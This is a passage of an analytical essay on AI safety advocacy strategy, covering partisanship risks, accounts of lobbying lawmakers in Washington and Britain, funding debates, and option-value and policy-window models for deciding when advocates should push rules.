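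Democrats may also make AI a partisan issue without any involvement from safety advocates. In October 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to HR NEWS. If opposition to AI companies becomes part of the Democrats' economic programme, rules about catastrophic risk may look Democratic by association.

### Trump's accord and his attacks on guardrails

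On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic signed a year after Sacks had treated it as an opponent. Trump called the accord a "constitution", according to The Pulse of NH.

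He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Two weeks before the signing, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the day of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology. These positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that bind companies. He can then ask companies to behave well and take credit for it, while opposing any law that would require it.

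In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll that began eight days after the accord was signed, 61% of Georgia's Republicans still preferred more government regulation to leaving it to the companies. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from about the same time, in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration too casual about the risks.

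Republican voters could turn against AI regulation even if Republican politicians send mixed signals about it. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican politicians were also ambiguous about climate change for years, and that Republican voters grew skeptical because the Democratic message was so clear and prominent. So far, no politician is as closely associated with AI safety as Al Gore was with climate change. The best-known people who warn about AI are scientists and company executives, and this may be the subject's best protection against becoming partisan.

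### Only bills with sponsors from both parties

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, advised AI safety advocates to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. He thinks they ignored this principle between 2022 and 2024, for example when they pushed for Biden's executive order on AI. An executive order has no co-sponsors, so in his view advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse its contents publicly.

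He also thought the order was a mistake because it reduced the danger only slightly and used up goodwill the advocates needed later. It would have made companies report the results of safety tests, but a company could have reported that its model was dangerous and released it anyway. Preventing that required further policies, probably through Congress, and in his view going around Congress made those harder to get. But he did not think the damage was permanent. Republican staff he spoke to in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to see what position the new administration would take.

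His opponents reply that in 2023 executive action was the only option. The House had no Speaker for three weeks that October, and the bipartisan licensing plan from Hawley and Blumenthal never became law. The Defense Production Act already let Biden demand reports. People who expected dangerous AI within a few years could not count on a later Congress doing better. Biden's executive order also made safety tests a normal topic of government, and requiring companies to report bad results gives them a reason to avoid those results.

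This is a good reply on speed, but it does not explain why advocates couldn't have sought Republican support for the reporting rules while Biden's staff drafted the order. Even if they had, Republicans might have opposed the order for its parts on discrimination, which AI safety advocates did not control. An order limited to national security might have lasted longer, but Biden had other supporters to satisfy.

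Some of the order's benefits outlasted its repeal. The American institute for testing AI, which the administration set up when it issued the order, still exists under a new name, and three states have copied the order's compute threshold. The visible loss from the repeal was the reporting requirement, which would not have existed without the order.

Green-Lowe's rule gives each party a veto, so good bills can fail because no Republican is willing to back them, as in the spoiler case. SB 1047's listed coauthors were both Democrats, so under a strict version of the rule, advocates would not have endorsed it. A bill can also satisfy the rule without avoiding the harm. One maverick Republican sponsor is enough to pass the test, but most voters will never hear of that sponsor if a Democratic president becomes the bill's public face. The climate evidence suggests that advocates should pay more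 attention to who speaks for a bill on television than to who sponsors it.

The rule makes little difference to federal bills, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and Democrats don't have that many on their own. But in states where Democrats have large majorities, it could stop bills that would otherwise pass.

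## The reply that caution cost valuable time

Under Green-Lowe's rule, advocates would lose some bills that could have passed. Critics of caution similarly argue that the usual advice before 2023, which was to hold back, left AI safety advocates unprepared just when governments wanted help. The forum question *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, building political contacts and writing answers to predictable objections.

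### The argument in steps

Officials' interest in AI surged in 2023, but few safety advocates had proposals or contacts ready, so they used the opportunity less well than they could have. Companies organised soon afterwards. The argument is that advocates would have prepared in the years before if respected people hadn't told them to wait, and that better laws would have followed.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
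|---|---|---|
| Interest surged in 2023 | Documented | Open letters, the Bletchley summit, Biden's order |
| Few advocates had proposals or contacts | Mostly documented | Advocates' own accounts |
| Industry was ready soon after | Documented | Counts of lobbying meetings, the campaign against SB 1047 |
| Advocates could have prepared earlier | Inferred | A few people did |
| Caution stopped them | Disputed | Statements by Flynn and Bergal, but the field was also small |
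| Preparation would have produced better laws | Inferred | No direct evidence |

In 2023, industry was already meeting senior European Commission officials about AI far more often than other groups were. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 such meetings that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures appear in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank.

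Some advocates were ready. Horizon's fellows and RAND's licensing plan had reached congressional offices by the autumn of 2023. But only a handful of people were involved, and few others in the field had the same access.

### Wasil's meetings in Washington

Akash Wasil started working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, with little policy experience. While helping to answer a federal request for comments on AI accountability, he wondered what policymakers would make of his ideas. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, hath's interview with Wasil (forum name Orpheus), recounts that he began by consulting 10 to 20 people in the field. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff.

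Most of the people Wasil consulted thought the work was important and neglected but found the decision confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to go. Under 80,000 Hours' consultation rule, objections from a "significant minority" should stop a project. One objector in ten or twenty probably doesn't meet that threshold, so Wasil arguably followed the cautious advice and still went.

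Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June, mostly with junior and mid-level staff who had answered a mass email. They were grateful that someone would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is, though he had expected some of them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers, about one for every fifteen meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding them.

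Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He had a paper of more than 20 pages, and said that next time he would bring a short bill and a one-page summary. This is good evidence that advocates lacked proposals in a usable form, but not that a bill would have passed. Wasil came away thinking that Congress usually does nothing.

The damage that cautious people feared did not visibly occur. Some staffers introduced him to colleagues, others sent him work their offices were drafting, and he met two members of Congress. But he pointed out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he had worsened their view of AI safety. He also rarely emphasised superintelligence or loss of control, so the meetings did not fully test whether that message would sound absurd, as people feared.

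Wasil thought the dominant culture among AI policy people in Washington was too dismissive of newcomers and had slowed new efforts considerably. He also thought it reasonable to fear that politically clumsy newcomers would weaken existing work. He wanted experienced people to give newcomers specific warnings and tips instead of general discouragement.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, tried a blunter message. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots.

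ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a public campaign that acknowledged extinction as a concern and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group that lawmakers would never support such strong wording, but one in three of the lawmakers it met agreed to. García Martínez found that she could not make the claim about extinction convincingly on her own authority, so she first showed lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its signatories, then explained the reasons for concern.

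*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and had 112 supporters. The ratio of supporters to lawmakers briefed had risen from about one in three to about three in four, but this doesn't necessarily mean that briefings had become more effective. If about 24 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, about 88 signed later, while the group briefed only about 80 more. Some lawmakers probably signed well after their briefing, or without one.

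Alfour writes that people who had warned ControlAI about "downside risks" were wrong. The signatures refute the prediction that lawmakers would refuse, but they are weak evidence about harm. A lawmaker who thought the briefing foolish could have declined to sign, and might have been less willing to meet the next AI group. As García Martínez says, parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she judged success by what they did afterwards. That is a sensible way to measure support, but it would miss people who quietly lost interest.

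Both accounts are self-reports by people with a stake in the answer. Both people were also working in favourable conditions. Wasil reached Congress months after ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject. In February 2025, while García Martínez was holding her briefings, Britain's technology secretary said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

### The Center for AI Policy and its funders

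The Center for AI Policy, which Green-Lowe ran, lobbied Congress full-time for about two years. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits, liability reform and emergency powers. It also drafted more modest bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning.

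A former employee who reviewed the group's record after it closed in 2025 conceded that nobody really knows how much it achieved. The clearest results were three cases in which offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that expanded a safety office's powers. Nobody the employee spoke to argued that the group had done more harm than good, although critics may be reluctant to say so to someone who has just lost a job.

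The group closed because it ran out of money, and its staff disagreed with funders about why. The employee accepted that the group was partly to blame, because it had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members had left early. But the employee also thought that funders' standards for advocacy were so high that very few groups could meet them. The employee had at first believed that funders opposed advocacy altogether, but dropped that view after talking to people who knew them.

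No funder seems to have published a detailed reply. People familiar with the decisions told the employee that the group struggled to raise money mostly because of its own failings. According to the employee, funders' general worries were that a weak group takes up officials' time and that advocacy can entrench bad policy or make an issue partisan.

The employee answered the concern about officials' time by saying that good meetings create more interest. Representative Bill Foster, for example, spoke at one of the group's events and has since attended others on AI safety. But Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one poor meeting could use up all of that time, which supports the funders' caution.

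Funders did pay for some advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to the Center for AI Policy and several similar groups, and Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger Washington group. The employee guessed that about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, goes to direct advocacy. The true share could be between 1% and 15%, because funders don't publish every grant.

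Asya Bergal, a funder, has since moved some way towards the critics. In 2022 she defended a high bar for projects that involved contact with policymakers. By 2026 she was working at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and argued that many people joining research organisations would do more good by building the field, for instance by starting groups that recruit and train others. The two views are compatible because recruiting people is different from lobbying.

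### Fewer than 60 advocates

In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure the imbalance between research and advocacy by going through the websites and staff profiles of organisations that work on AI governance in the United States. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. He left out his own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, as well as government employees and most professors. He withheld the list of names for privacy but offered to show it to people with a good reason.

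Many researchers also spend some time with policymakers. Green-Lowe assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates. That changes the totals to about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

He thinks the ratio is backwards because research in this field helps mainly by making advocates more effective. One researcher's work can help many advocates, but when there are already several researchers for each advocate, he thinks another researcher would add almost nothing and would do more good by becoming an advocate.

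The analogy works only if everyone already knows what to build. If experts disagree about whether a law would help, research may show that advocates should ask for something else. Green-Lowe replies that some policies are now clearly better than nothing, such as requiring developers to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they release very expensive models. That is a reasonable claim about 2025, but it doesn't show that the ratio was wrong in 2018, when he had made no count and when, by Flynn's account, people in the field agreed on far fewer policies.

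### Political will as the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* applies the argument to 2026. It claims that governments and companies are failing to apply existing safety measures because most people in power don't believe there is a serious problem. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He bases this largely on his own meetings in Europe and at international bodies, and says readers should discount his view because he runs an organisation that does such work.

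He describes policymakers as moving through four stages: learning that serious people are worried, becoming convinced, pushing for action, and continuing to push even when it hurts them. By his count, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number doubles about every five and a half months. But a rise from five to 40 is only three doublings in more than three years, or one about every fourteen months, so the faster rate can describe only part of the period.

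The post also argues that one meeting is rarely enough, citing research on doorstep conversations in which ten minutes of careful discussion shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people, so funders shouldn't reject a new group just because another already covers the same institution. If one good meeting barely moves an official, one meeting with a clumsy advocate may also do little damage, unless bad impressions last longer than good ones.

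As evidence that others share its priorities, the post cites a survey of people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers collected answers in February from 59 people who agreed to publication. Respondents could choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

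The survey is weaker support than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views and circulated memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers accepted that this could have some effect, but thought many attendees had formed their views beforehand. "Policy and governance" also includes research. The question was about where to add resources, so someone who chose advocacy may still have thought existing research essential. There was broad agreement in memos written for the summit that talent, not money, was the main constraint on AI safety, which casts some doubt on the claim that funders are what holds advocacy back.

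### Objections to the political-will argument

Several commenters on the post doubted its premise that the field already knows what to ask for. One asked how anyone could know that current safety measures would work on future systems, such as ones that keep learning after release. CeSIA's head replied that he wasn't claiming they would, and argued that requiring outside testing and incident reports would produce the evidence needed to find out. His argument is a good defence of transparency rules but a weaker one of licences or bans, which depend on knowing more about the danger in advance.

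Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the post's use of his numbers. The post had quoted his estimate that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with today's level of effort to about 7% under a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He now thought the fall would be significantly smaller, and CeSIA's head agreed to change the 7% to 19%. The benefit is still very large if the estimates are roughly right, but it depends on an international agreement, which persuading a thousand officials might not produce.

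A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying thought that persuading officials would be very hard unless voters or donors wanted the same thing. A reader who agreed with most of the post also argued that public pressure would force elected officials to engage with the problem. CeSIA's head replied that a French video on superintelligence, which his group had helped bring about, drew five million views, but the group's concrete policy wins had come from in-person conversations. Another commenter thought that governments rarely legislate well on hypothetical dangers and would act effectively only after something had gone wrong. The post's answer is that a crisis leads to good rules only if officials already understand what it means.

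The post also dismisses the fear of backlash rather quickly, saying that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules already flawed. But by its own count, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had spoken about these risks, which suggests the issue was not yet partisan. Leicht thinks advocates lost ground by asking for too much too soon. If he is right, more lobbying in the same style would have made things worse.

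Officials' awareness is hard to measure, as a disputed figure in the post shows. The post reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A commenter used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. CeSIA's head accepted that his search had been too narrow, but on rereading he found only about nine submissions that described an existential danger.

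### Would lobbying have worked in 2018?

Lobbyists would probably have found far fewer listeners in 2018. Wasil doubted that he could have arranged so many meetings in 2023 about any subject other than AI, and AI did not attract the same interest five years earlier, before staff had used a chatbot. A reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* made the same point about the public, arguing that people had found the economy and health care far more pressing for 15 years and that nothing had suggested this would change so suddenly.

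Congress had some interest in AI. In August 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in 2021 focused heavily on competition with China. The commission might have listened to safety advocates, who could perhaps have gained some of the advantage klevanoff hoped for from introducing AI as a question of safety first. But they might also have helped convince the commission that AI was a decisive weapon.

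Policy proposals made at the time would probably have been poor. According to the same reply, policy aims were unclear in advance and any plan would have gone stale every couple of years. For example, if advocates had won more government money for AI research in 2018, some would probably have regretted it later, as Muehlhauser's change of mind on the subject suggests.

The field was also tiny, and the reply listed what its members had already done. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on AI safety research and joined DeepMind, Rob Miles made videos for the public, Kelsey Piper wrote for *Vox*, and Jason Matheny co-chaired the group behind the government's 2016 AI research plan and later founded CSET. The alternative was to move technical researchers into media work that many had no talent for. Another commenter rejected the premise, saying that AI risk had become a respectable concern by 2023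 because of earlier groundwork.

These replies are convincing about 2018 but weaker for the last two years before the surge. Dan Hendrycks wrote that by 2022 he expected a surge of interest, partly because he thought Google would start treating AI as a threat to its search engine. He cut back his technical work to write introductions to AI risk and run a competition for short arguments about it. The following May, his organisation released the one-sentence statement on extinction that both Wasil and García Martínez used in their meetings. Hendrycks may be overstating his foresight in retrospect, but the work he did that year is documented.

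A respondent, apparently Shah, admitted that he had expected support to grow gradually. He said that if he had foreseen such a sudden change, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. The organiser of AI Safety Info, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI risk, blamed the movement's culture more directly, saying that it had few doers compared with thinkers and that some of the thinkers had discouraged broad outreach.

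The most plausible loss is therefore a year or two of drafting and practice around 2021 and 2022, not a decade of lobbying. Much of that work would have carried little risk, because people can write model bills and show them to hostile lawyers without asking a legislator to introduce anything. Someone who had done so might have learned before 2024 that opponents would attack a perjury clause, which became their favourite argument against SB 1047. The companies would still have had strong commercial reasons to oppose the bill.

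## Acting early or waiting: how to compare the risks

By being cautious before 2023, AI safety advocates may have lost a year or two of preparation, but they may have avoided mistakes that nobody can now observe. Anyone with a policy proposal today must also choose between using it now and improving it first. Economists and political scientists have studied both options, mostly outside AI policy.

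### What waiting can buy

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to the environment. In the simplest version, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out, someone can develop a piece of land now or later but can never restore it. By the second period, people have learned what the land is worth in each state. An owner who has preserved it can still pick the better use, and one who has developed it can't. The advantage of waiting is

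option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after learning, and the second is the value of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because extra information can't make a free choice worse on average.

In a hypothetical example, a bill has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm, and nobody can repeal it. Passing it today has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. An advocate who could first find out whether the bill was good or harmful would pass it only if it was good, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The option value of waiting is the difference, 32.

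Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because people learn while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that this reasoning also assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. The assumption holds for some of what AI advocates need to know, since AI systems improve and researchers study them regardless of what lobbyists do. But advocates learn other things by acting. Wasil went to Congress without draft legislation and learned there that staff wanted it.

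Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) applied the idea to the effective altruism movement in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They defined the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of going back. A movement can easily ally itself with a political party but will struggle to become nonpartisan again, so staying nonpartisan keeps both options open. They also noted that restraint may not keep an option open forever. If there is always some small chance that a movement takes the irreversible step, it will almost certainly take it eventually. At 3% a year, the chance that it has done so reaches about 60% after thirty years.

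### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why control tends to come too early or too late. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive because companies and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers on responsible innovation often cite this dilemma and his advice to make decisions easy to correct. They think these researchers neglect his other remedies, such as keeping several options open and choosing technologies that still perform well after mistakes.

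The dilemma explains why the cases for waiting and for acting are often strong at the same time. Early on, advocates know the least about how to write a good rule but also face the least opposition. SB 1047's first draft illustrates the lack of knowledge, and Leading the Future illustrates the opposition that later advocates faced.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of the dilemma, yet civilian reactors have killed far fewer people than critics feared. Rich countries also allowed millions of polluting cars onto the road and later cut their emissions. Regulators could catch up because they already understood exhaust gases, even when the engines were new.

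AI looks harder to manage, since the article lists newly discovered ways of causing harm and broad, poorly defined capabilities among the risks that societies manage worst. Catching up later also works only if the damage in the meantime can be repaired, and it couldn't be if people permanently lost control of AI.

While legislators wait to make specific rules for AI, courts can still apply existing law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom appointed, recalls the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, notes that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, unlike space travel when it was new. Existing law makes waiting less risky where the harms are ordinary. It helps much less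 with a catastrophe, because courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of why waiting can fail. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, summarise his model as three streams that mostly flow separately:

- In the problem stream, officials notice some problems and ignore most others.
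- In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions and make them acceptable to one another.
- In the politics stream, elections, public mood and interest groups change what politicians are willing to do.

Major change becomes possible when the problem, policy and politics streams meet, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts faster than specialists can develop a solution, so one has to exist before officials want it.

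While they wait, Kingdon's advocates circulate papers, have lunch with people, testify at hearings, draft bills, and improve their proposals in response to colleagues' objections. Before 2023, many people in AI safety instead avoided concrete proposals while they waited.

A window can close because a crisis passes or a key official leaves, according to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. It can also close because people think the problem is solved, so an early but weak measure can close a window. Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies could do this if legislators decide it has dealt with the problem.

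Multiple streams theory explains past policy windows better than it forecasts new ones. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report criticism that researchers define its main terms inconsistently. Nobody can say with much confidence that a window is about to close or has closed for good. Interest in AI safety surged in 2023, faded by the Paris summit of early 2025 and returned in 2026, by which time the AI industry had a super PAC. People who missed the first window therefore got a second, but with organized industry money already in politics.

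### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter. As before, a good move gains 100, a bad one loses 80, and acting now succeeds with probability 0.6, so it is worth 28. Waiting raises the probability of success to 0.8, perhaps because advocates have tested the draft on hostile lawyers. If the window stays open, waiting is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64

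This is slightly more than the 60 that perfect knowledge of the original bill would have given, because the advocates have also improved the bill.

Let c be the chance that the window closes during the wait, and suppose at first that the advocates get nothing if it does. Waiting is then worth (1 − c) × 64, which beats acting now as long as c is below 36/64, or about 56%.

Others may use the time, however. If closure also lets companies or rival campaigners shape the field, at a loss of 40, waiting is worth (1 − c) × 64 − c × 40. The limit falls to 36/104, or about 35%. In general,

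highest acceptable chance of closure = (W − A) / (W + L)

where A is the value of acting now, W is the value of waiting if the window stays open, and L is the loss if it closes. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Acting now (A) | Waiting, if the window stays open (W) | Limit if closure costs nothing more | Limit if closure costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 64 | 56% | 35% |
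| A bad move loses only 20 | 52 | 76 | 32% | 21% |
| A bad move loses 150 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 56% |
| Waiting raises success only to 0.65 | 28 | 37 | 24% | 12% |
| Waiting raises success to 0.95 | 28 | 91 | 69% | 48% |

The choice depends heavily on how long the damage would last. If advocates can withdraw a bad bill and apologise, a moderate risk of losing the opportunity is enough to justify acting. If the mistake would stay in law for decades, waiting is nearly always better. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* supports the case for waiting, noting that governments rarely repeal regulations.

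But reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) explains. If an advocate draws politicians' attention to an issue too soon, the politicians may forget it, or they might have noticed it a year later anyway. In both cases the damage fades without anyone repairing it.

The amount learned by waiting has just as large an effect, and Flynn and klevanoff seem to have disagreed most about this in 2017. Flynn hoped for a lot from research, while klevanoff expected little from it and worried about what others would do in the meantime. On klevanoff's assumptions, which match the table's fourth row and last column, a 12% chance of the window closing is enough reason to act. Someone with Flynn's hopes for research and his view of bad laws could accept a risk several times larger and keep waiting. The two could therefore agree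 on how long the window would last and still give opposite advice.

Waiting can also make success less likely. MichaelA thinks that most good actions lose value with delay. One reason would be that an industry uses the time to organise. If a year's wait cuts the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.55, waiting is worth 19, and acting now is better even if the window is certain to stay open.

### How soon the window closes

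How long it is acceptable to wait depends on the yearly risk that the window will close. If that risk is 20%, the cumulative chance that the window has closed passes the lower limit of 35% just before the end of the second year and the upper limit of 56% late in the fourth. At 5% a year, it takes about eight years to reach 35% and sixteen to reach 56%.

Forecasts of AI progress matter here because very capable AI could permanently close the window for making rules. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor, with no human involvement, at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If that event closed the window, waiting two years from the end of 2026 would mean a roughly 60% chance of missing it, by Clark's estimate.

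Other forecasters expect far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found that its median expert gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year if spread evenly, so there would be only about a 4% chance of it arriving during a two-year wait.

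Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The institute has said that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason not to plan around 4%. Neither forecast covers the chance that the political opportunity closes for ordinary reasons, such as a lost election, which could happen first.

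Short forecasts also change the other inputs. They leave less time to learn, and advocates who fail have no time for a second attempt. But a bad reputation that would last ten years does less harm if the crucial decisions come in two. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expresses uncertainty about whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but says that if they are, the costs of inaction now are "extremely high".

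### Comparing actions by reversibility and reach

Advocates choose among actions that differ in how many people they affect and how easy they are to undo, though the example so far has treated acting as a single step. The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

| Action | Whom it reaches | How easy it is to undo | What advocates learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mostly other specialists | Easy, unless it reveals something dangerous | Whether a proposal survives criticism |
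| Consultation response | Officials, and anyone who reads the public record | Fairly easy, since a later response can correct it | Which questions officials are asking |
| Private briefing | One office at a time | Hard within that office, with little effect elsewhere | Objections, and who might sponsor a bill |
| Transparency rule | Every developer it covers | Moderate, since legislators can amend it | What developers do about safety |
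| Liability bill | Developers, insurers, courts and injured people | Hard, once contracts and court rulings rely on it | Little until the first lawsuits |
| Mass campaign | The public and potential opponents | Very hard | Which messages work, but only after people have heard them |

The first three let advocates learn without waiting for others to produce the information. Suppose that in the worked example, idle waiting would raise the probability of success only to 0.65, while a year of drafting and briefings would raise it to 0.8. The work is then worth 27 units if the window stays open. If it also has a 10% chance of doing 20 units of damage, the expected damage is 2 units. Even someone who agrees with everything else Flynn wrote would find it hard to justify skipping the work.

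Research also has some risk. 80,000 Hours warns that any paper in a young field may be somebody's introduction to it, so mediocre work can put off the most promising students. It suggests that researchers who are in doubt share their work privately with a chosen group instead of posting it publicly.

Transparency rules bind companies, so they are a much bigger step than a briefing. But a bad rule mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. Good rules also produce evidence that improves later ones. The main danger is that legislators pass a transparency rule and move on to other issues.

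Legislators need more certainty before passing a liability bill. Exposing developers to unlimited claims could stop useful work, while protecting them too generously would give them a strong interest in keeping that protection. Courts can already hear negligence claims, so people harmed by AI would still have some legal protection if legislators waited.

Mass campaigns can change the politics stream, which private briefings rarely do. They are also the hardest to reverse, partly because campaign groups hire quickly and would then have to dismiss staff to change course. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may reasonably accept that difficulty.

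Whether to act early also depends on who is acting. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who already have the training and contacts should take on risky projects that others should avoid. In AI policy, a former committee lawyer might draft a liability bill while a newcomer starts by responding to consultations.

### Policies that serve goals governments already have

Some proposals don't need to wait for governments to become interested in AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve an existing aim. She advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and gives three examples:

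- Governments could support AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would help against engineered diseases and appeal to ministers who want growth.
- They could pay for bodies that monitor AI capabilities, like Britain's AI Security Institute. These also help a government to spot useful technology and foreign threats.
- They could prepare for an AI-related emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks on essential services.

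Policies that also serve another goal do less harm if they fail. A vaccine programme is still useful if fears about AI prove exaggerated, and a minister who supports it on economic grounds has no reason to feel misled later. This holds only if the second benefit is real. Whittlestone insists that the policy must "genuinely" serve the other goal, and warns against using that goal as a pretext for safety measures.

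Advocates who propose only popular measures may never ask for the ones they think most important, because rules that stop a company from releasing a dangerous model rarely serve a government's plans for growth. Monitoring may also make officials more eager to build more capable AI.

Alongside these policies, Whittlestone wants advocates to keep making the case for safety and to write blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today, so that the blueprints are ready if an accident or a startling new capability changes politicians' minds.
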